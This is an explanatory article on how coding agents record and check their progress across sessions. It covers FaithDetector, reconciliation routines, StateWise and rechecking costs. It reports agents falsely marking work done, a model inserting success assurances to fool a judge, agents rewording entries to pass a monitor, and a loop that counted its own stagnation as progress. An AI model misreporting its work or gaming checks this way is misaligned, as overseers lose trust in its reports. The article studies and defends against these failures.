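The paper describes rewriting as the most damaging step, but forbidding it raised the score by only 6.8 points. Hiding the old entries as well added another 20. An agent that reads its earlier conclusions while writing new ones may carry over their mistakes. The notes in this test held lessons for solving similar tasks, so the figures don't show how often an agent would wrongly mark work as complete.

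### Automatic checks of reports

A harness can also have a model check a report against the session log before anyone relies on the report. Yang and colleagues built a tool for this, FaithDetector, using GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, looks for matching evidence in the log, and labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with reasons. Its instructions cover the types of error the researchers had found in real sessions. They compared it with the same model given only the log, the report and the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

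| Measure, on 2,356 claims | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. Recall is more useful for a progress record, because any unfaithful claim the detector misses can end up in the notes. For every 100 unfaithful claims, FaithDetector would find about 87 and raise 9 false alarms, while the plain prompt would find 60 and raise 16.

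FaithDetector reads the log but does not run the program. It can catch a "done" claim based on a test with a mock client, but would probably accept one based on a flawed test that passed. Yang and colleagues caution that their labels may share the detector's errors. They haven't tested whether its warnings change what developers or later agents do.

A project that can't check every report this thoroughly should probably check claims of success first. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the builder acknowledged failure or partial completion, but they contradicted 9 of the other 40.

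Using a detector's verdicts as a training reward is riskier. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent may learn to evade an imperfect detector instead of reporting more accurately. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to simulate an agent's environment learned to insert assurances of success into its output. This raised its scores from a judge without making its predictions more accurate.

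The same problem can arise without training. Jarmak warns that a harness which retries until a monitor raises no objection selects for behavior that the monitor misses. If an agent can reword its entry until FaithDetector accepts it, the final wording may be harder to fault without being more accurate. The harness can avoid this by leaving the feature marked as failing until the agent supplies new evidence or a person reviews the claim.

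## Checking and correcting the record when work resumes

Some false entries will get into an agent's notes despite every check at the time of writing, and accurate entries can become outdated. The start of a session is a good time to look for both, because the new agent has not yet done any work that relies on them. But it has to collect new evidence, because the earlier agent's context is gone.

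### A fixed routine before new work

In the harness that Anthropic described in November 2025, every coding session was supposed to begin in much the same way:

1. Run `pwd`, a command that prints the current folder, because the agent may edit only files there.
2. Read the progress log and the recent git commits to learn what earlier sessions worked on.
3. Read the feature list to find the most important feature still marked as failing.
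4. Run init.sh to start the development server.
5. Test the basic functions in a browser. For the claude.ai clone, this meant opening a new chat, sending a message and receiving a reply.
6. Fix anything that is broken, and only then start on a new feature.

Anthropic chose this order because an agent that starts a new feature in a broken app will probably make the problem worse. Only steps 4 and 5 produce new evidence about the product, since in the earlier steps the agent mostly reads what previous sessions wrote. If the New Chat button does nothing, the agent will discover this in step 5, even though the list marks the button "true". But it won't discover a broken PDF export, because the basic test doesn't cover that feature.

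In a prompt template by Swanson (2026), a tool returns up to three random features marked as passing, and the agent must retest one or two that are central to the app. If it finds any problem, it must immediately set the feature back to "false" and fix it before doing anything new.

### Reconciliation

Jarmak recommends starting from the actual state of the repository. This requires some information from the previous attempt, including its branch, the commit it started from, the commands it ran and its final commit, if it made one. An attempt that changed nothing should leave a record of that too. The new session then does the following:

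1. Read the actual branch and compare it with the recorded starting point.
2. Check which of the claimed files and other results exist.
3. Rerun whatever tests or checks the next decision depends on.
4. If the branch has moved for some other reason, resolve the mismatch before trusting the task list.

Step 1 would have been enough for the agent that inherited a ticked checklist and an empty branch.

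Jarmak's rule is to take evidence from the system that owns the state. If the notes describe a change to a database, the agent should read the database's current structure. If they describe a change to a cloud setting, it should read the value back from the cloud provider.

The agent also needs to know what to do about a mismatch. In Jarmak's system, a controller once gave several agents the wrong starting commit, and an automatic guard blocked one bad commit only after other work had begun. The repaired system inspects each workspace before the agent proceeds. If the workspace has the right starting commit, work continues. If it is on the wrong branch and contains nothing worth keeping, the system rebuilds it. If it contains work that can't be moved safely, the system stops with a visible error. This is one engineer's account, and Jarmak does not measure how many false entries reconciliation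 catches.

Reconciliation can also find finished work that the notes list as unfinished. If an agent emails a customer and crashes before recording it, its successor may send the same email again. Jarmak's remedy is to record the intended action and a unique identifier before carrying it out. The successor then retries with the same identifier, and a service that supports this returns the earlier result without repeating the action. If the service doesn't support it, the successor has to check the sent mail before retrying.

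### What each step can catch

Neither procedure covers all three kinds of failure. The upper three rows below come from Anthropic's routine and the lower three from Jarmak's.

| Step | Unfinished work marked as done | Mistaken belief | Altered requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log, commits and feature list | If the entries contradict each other | If the entries contradict each other | If the agent also reads old versions of the list |
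| Start the application | If it no longer starts | If the notes give the wrong way to start it | No |
| Test basic functions | If the fault affects those functions | If the belief is about those functions | No |
| Compare the branch with its starting point | If the code is missing or on another branch | If the belief is about the branch or version | If the comparison includes the feature list |
| Check that claimed results exist | If one is missing | If the belief is that something exists | If a whole entry is missing and the agent knows to look for it |
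| Rerun the evidence for the next decision | If the decision depends on that feature | If a test can settle the belief | No, because the test may follow the altered wording |

Altered requirements are the clearest gap, but a short script can catch some of them. If the first commit includes the feature list, the script can compare that version with the current one and report every difference outside the `passes` field, such as a deleted entry or a missing test step. It wouldn't catch a requirement that the first session left out, because the agent needs the user's original request for that. Swanson's template has the agent read the original specification at the start of every session, which at least gives it a chance to notice the omission.

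An agent can also skip a step or misreport the result. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a set-up in which one agent assigns tasks to others and then checks whether they changed only the files they had declared. According to the paper, this check is only as reliable as the agent's adherence to the protocol, because the same agent runs it and records the outcome. The harness could do much of the start-of-session work, such as comparing commits, looking for files and running saved tests, and then give the agent the output. The agent would still have to judge some things, such as whether a page looks right.

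### Correcting every copy

When a check reveals a false entry, the agent has to correct the file that later sessions will read. An agent in one of Yang and colleagues' cases did this with its count of to-do items.

A false claim may also appear in the progress log and in a commit message. Jarmak advises naming one authoritative source for each fact and treating other copies as derived from it. If a task queue lists step nine as ready while a progress file lists it as complete, the agent needs such a rule to choose well between them. It can then correct the authoritative source and regenerate or ignore the rest. It should also retest features that an earlier session built on the false entry, since correcting the entry doesn't repair them.

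Developers can test whether an agent can resume work from its saved files before relying on them. Jarmak suggests stopping an agent partway through a task and starting another with only those files. The new agent should identify the same completed steps and choose the same next step as the first. If it needs an open session or a file that nobody saved, the record is incomplete. This test would probably have exposed the fault in the tool that deleted uncommitted code but kept the ticked checklist.

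### StateWise: repairing the records behind an action

When a project has hundreds of entries, an agent needs some way to decide which to check. StateWise, the system built by Peng and colleagues, starts from the action that the agent is about to take. It intervenes before any action with outside effects, such as pushing code to a server. In the example of the protected branch, it would work like this:

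1. **Find the records that drive the action.** The agent proposes a force push. StateWise removes or changes one related record at a time and has the agent plan again, with everything else the same. If changing `branch_is_protected` leads the agent to open a pull request instead, the force push depends on that record.
2. **Check those records.** Software can observe whether a branch is protected, so StateWise looks up the setting without changing anything. If the record concerned what the developer wanted, it would ask the developer a specific question.
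3. **Correct the stored entry.** The value becomes "true" for this branch only. StateWise keeps the old value and the evidence for the change as a history.
4. **Plan again.** The agent now has the corrected record and proposes a pull request.
5. **Check the new action.** StateWise compares it with the verified records, the safety rules and the agent's permissions. If the action fails this check, or if an important record remains unresolved, StateWise stops.

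The test in step 1 builds on the definition of a decision-critical record:

`Δ(r) = d(a, P(T, I(S)))`

As before, a is the proposed action, P is the planner, T is the task, and I(S) is the set of retrieved records with record r removed or changed. The function d measures how much two actions differ, including in what they do, what they act on and their scope. If Δ(r) is greater than zero, the record probably influenced the action. StateWise also checks some records with unclear results, but only when the action has serious consequences and the record is closely linked to it.

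In 150 coding tasks, each with one wrong record, the agent produced correct and safe outcomes 93.3 percent of the time with StateWise and 38.7 percent of the time alone. StateWise recorded no unsafe actions. The agent alone achieved only 80.7 percent even with correct records, so some of the improvement must have come from something other than undoing the planted error, perhaps the developer's answers or the checks on other records.

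Peng and colleagues also removed parts of StateWise to see which mattered. Most of the benefit came from finding the right value and storing it. Without the step that checks records, the share of correct and safe outcomes fell by 78.7 percentage points, and without the stored correction it fell by 76.7 points. In both cases, the agent completed none of the tasks that required an operation. Removing either the second round of planning or the final check lowered the share by only 2.7 points.

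### Why the correction has to be stored

Peng and colleagues also tried StateWise on their four-task sequences, starting from a wrong record. After a repair in the first task, it got 92.7 percent of the later tasks right, about the same as the 91.7 percent for an agent that had correct records from the beginning.

Methods that did not repair the record scored between 1.0 and 6.2 percent on those later tasks. One screened memories by their origin, another intervened when an action looked risky, and a third asked for clarification when the agent was uncertain. Screening by origin and asking for clarification could both miss a wrong record, because it can come from a trusted source and leave the agent certain. Blocking a risky action doesn't help with the next task, because the agent reads the same wrong record again. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because these methods were not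 designed to correct stored records.

Human approval had a similar limit on single tasks. When the agent had to request approval for each action, it took no unsafe actions, but only 36.0 percent of the outcomes were correct. Including the agent's reasons in the request raised this to 40.7 percent. An agent whose force push is refused can still be unaware that the branch is protected.

### Why "refresh your information" is not enough

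An agent simply told to refresh its information reached a correct and safe outcome in only 42.0 percent of tasks and took unsafe actions in 15.3 percent. In the same comparison, StateWise scored 88.7 percent, slightly lower than in the main test.

The agent reached the correct outcome in 63 of the 150 tasks (42.0 percent). It didn't refresh anything in 45 tasks, but that explains only part of the poor result, because it also failed in at least 42 of the 105 tasks where it did refresh something.

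The instruction left the agent to choose what to inspect, and an agent relying on a wrong record has little reason to check the facts that the record gets wrong. If it believes a branch is unprotected, it may reasonably list the files and look for uncommitted changes but not look up the branch's settings. It may also find the current setting but keep a plan based on the old one. Peng and colleagues conclude that an agent must collect current information and also identify and revise the beliefs behind its plan.

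A better instruction would name the facts to check. For example, the harness could require the agent to recheck the branch's protection settings before a force push. This is easy for a few dangerous operations, but someone has to know in advance which facts each operation depends on.

### Where StateWise may not carry over

The researchers planted one error at a time, but an ordinary progress record may contain several that support each other. If both the project log and a memory file wrongly describe the branch as unprotected, removing either one might leave the plan unchanged because the agent still has the other, so neither would seem to matter. StateWise's rule about unclear cases could still catch such errors, but these tests don't show how often. Peng and colleagues call for studies of interacting records and conflicting corrections.

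Simulated developers answered the questions in the tests, but a real developer may be asleep or may have forgotten why they made a choice. The researchers also supplied the read-only checks and a description of which records can support which actions. StateWise worked about as well on repositories and types of record it had not encountered during development, but it still had suitable checks for them. A server setting is easy to look up, but finding out why an audio player is silent may require an experiment.

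If an agent always works on the most important unfinished feature, the test in step 1 could flag nearly all of 100 completion marks, because changing any higher-priority feature from "true" to "false" would change the agent's plan. Asking which finished features the new code will rely on is probably more useful.

### Challenging beliefs that no test covers

In a July 2026 paper on agents that run in long loops, Park and Choi propose a separate review of an agent's deepest assumptions. The agent keeps a short written list of them. At regular intervals, and whenever something goes wrong repeatedly, it must state what the alternative is if each assumption is wrong, and the grounds for keeping or discarding it.

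An earlier component could instead have caused the audio player's silence, since the working bypass doesn't rule that out. Claude believed it had cleared Mt. Moon, but the alternative is that it had never reached the other side.

The review would be more useful with a third question: what could the agent observe that would be different if the alternative were true? Without such an observation, the agent can write a fluent defense of its assumption and leave the entry unchanged.

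Park and Choi did not test this review by itself. They describe it as an unvalidated design note from a web service that ran an autonomous loop for about six weeks, and they acknowledge that the model's ability limits how well the review can work. Their service also shows how a review can fail. The loop measured its own progress by whether it produced new analysis, and it accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated while outside measures such as signups stayed at zero or did not change. When it identified the stagnation, it counted that finding as more analysis. After the developers switched to judging it by outside results, it began releasing changes to the product, though this was a single case without a control group.

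*StateHarness* uses a separate diagnostic session to search older evidence for stale assumptions, contradictions, repeated approaches and findings that have become relevant again. Successful warnings go into the working agent's brief before its next decision. Using a separate session avoids having the agent review its own reasoning with all of that reasoning in its context. The notes can still mislead the separate session, as they misled the critic that watched Gemini play Pokémon, so it needs access to the original observations.

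The list should be short and contain beliefs that would change the plan if they were wrong. Warnings and prohibitions are good candidates, since an agent that obeys them never tests them. For a rule such as "never repeat this discount", the review could require the agent to ask whether the person who set the rule still wants it.

### What rechecking costs

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a project has 200 features and each session adds one. If every session retests all the earlier features, the total number of checks is:

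`0 + 1 + 2 + … + 199 = 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900`

If each session retests at most five, the total is:

`0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 195 × 5 = 985`

At two minutes per check, the difference is large:

| What each session retests | Checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier features | 19,900 | 663 hours |
| At most five | 985 | 33 hours |
| At most five, plus all 200 once at the end | 1,185 | 40 hours |

The saving comes at the price of slower discovery. With 100 finished features and five chosen at random, any given feature has a 5 percent chance of selection per session:

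`average wait = 1 / (5/100) = 20 sessions`

If an agent tests only two of the 100 items each session, as it might under Swanson's template, it takes an average of 50 sessions to test a given faulty item. Finding the fault takes longer in practice because the list keeps growing and a test can miss the fault.

Errors made late in the project are the most likely to go undetected. With five random checks per session, a false mark present when 100 features are finished has about a 3 percent chance of never being sampled before the project ends. For one present when 180 are finished, the chance is 59 percent. This is a good reason to run the full retest at the end, which adds less than seven hours.

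A better use of five checks than random choice would be to retest the newest feature, which no other session has examined, and the four that have gone longest without a test. With 100 features, the agent would get through the older ones in about 25 sessions, whereas random sampling could leave some untested for longer. But the feature list would need to record a date or commit for each test, which Anthropic's format doesn't do.

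The calculation assumes that an agent carries out each check in a browser. If every feature had a saved automatic test that took two seconds, all 19,900 checks would take about 11 hours of computer time and few tokens. A project with good automatic tests should probably run them all and use the agent to check what the tests can't cover, including mistakes made in both a test and the code.

### Checking what the next step depends on

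Jarmak advises rerunning the evidence needed for the next decision, which usually gives a better order for the checks than choosing at random. If the next task is to let users rename a conversation, the new code will rely on New Chat creating a conversation, the server saving it and the sidebar displaying it, so the agent should test those three things first. It can test PDF export later, because a fault there won't affect the new code.

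A rough rule for whether a check is worthwhile is:

`check now if p × L > c`

Here p is the chance that the entry is false, L is the extra work if the agent finds out later, and c is the cost of checking. If p is 10 percent and building on a false entry would waste an hour, the expected loss is 6 minutes, so a two-minute check is worth doing. If nothing depends on the feature and later discovery would cost only 5 extra minutes, the expected loss is half a minute, and the check can wait for the full retest. (The rule assumes that the check would find the fault.)

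The loss from acting on a wrong record, L, can be much larger than the time needed to repair some code. A force push or a payment may be impossible to undo, so the agent should check the facts behind such actions even if the record is very likely to be correct.

Agents don't always know what their code depends on, so this method can miss problems. Adding a basic test of the app and a few older features to the checks for the next step would cover more. The earlier agent can help by listing pending checks separately from established results, as Yang and colleagues recommend, so that its successor knows where to begin.

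### Should agents ignore the notes?

A new session could ignore the notes and inspect the work from scratch, which would keep it from accepting false "done" marks or inheriting a mistaken explanation of a bug. The agent with the empty branch would have done better this way.

Fresh inspection works best for facts that an agent can check in the product itself, such as whether a button works. It is much worse at recovering reasons and intentions. The files won't show that a developer wants the payment code left alone, or that an obvious solution corrupted data in an earlier session. When Peng and colleagues deleted a false record, unsafe actions became much rarer, but the agent still failed most tasks because it lacked the correct fact.

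An inspection can also lead to the wrong conclusion, as when Anthropic's agents looked at a half-built app and declared it finished. An agent without a list of requirements is unlikely to notice a feature that nobody has started.

Checking the record also takes time. In *Handoff Debt*, agents that received only the files needed more steps than those that also received notes. The startup instructions in *StateHarness* tell the agent to preserve recorded facts about its environment so that it doesn't have to rediscover them. This is sensible for a fact such as which command starts the server, because a wrong command will usually fail and the agent will find out.

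When an agent resumes work, it should treat the completion marks and explanations of bugs in its notes as claims to test. It should check requirements and prohibitions against the user's original words or with the user. If it discards them, it has no specification left to test the product against.

Whether an agent reads its notes before or after testing may also matter. Anthropic's agents read the notes before they tested the app, while the cycle proposed by Park and Choi includes an instruction to measure the actual state first and not rely on saved summaries. Reading the notes first helps the agent know where to look, but it may also lead the agent to expect that everything works. A harness could avoid this by running the basic tests before the agent starts and placing the results above the notes. If the New Chat test failed, the agent would see that result before reading "New Chat: passing"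 in the notes.
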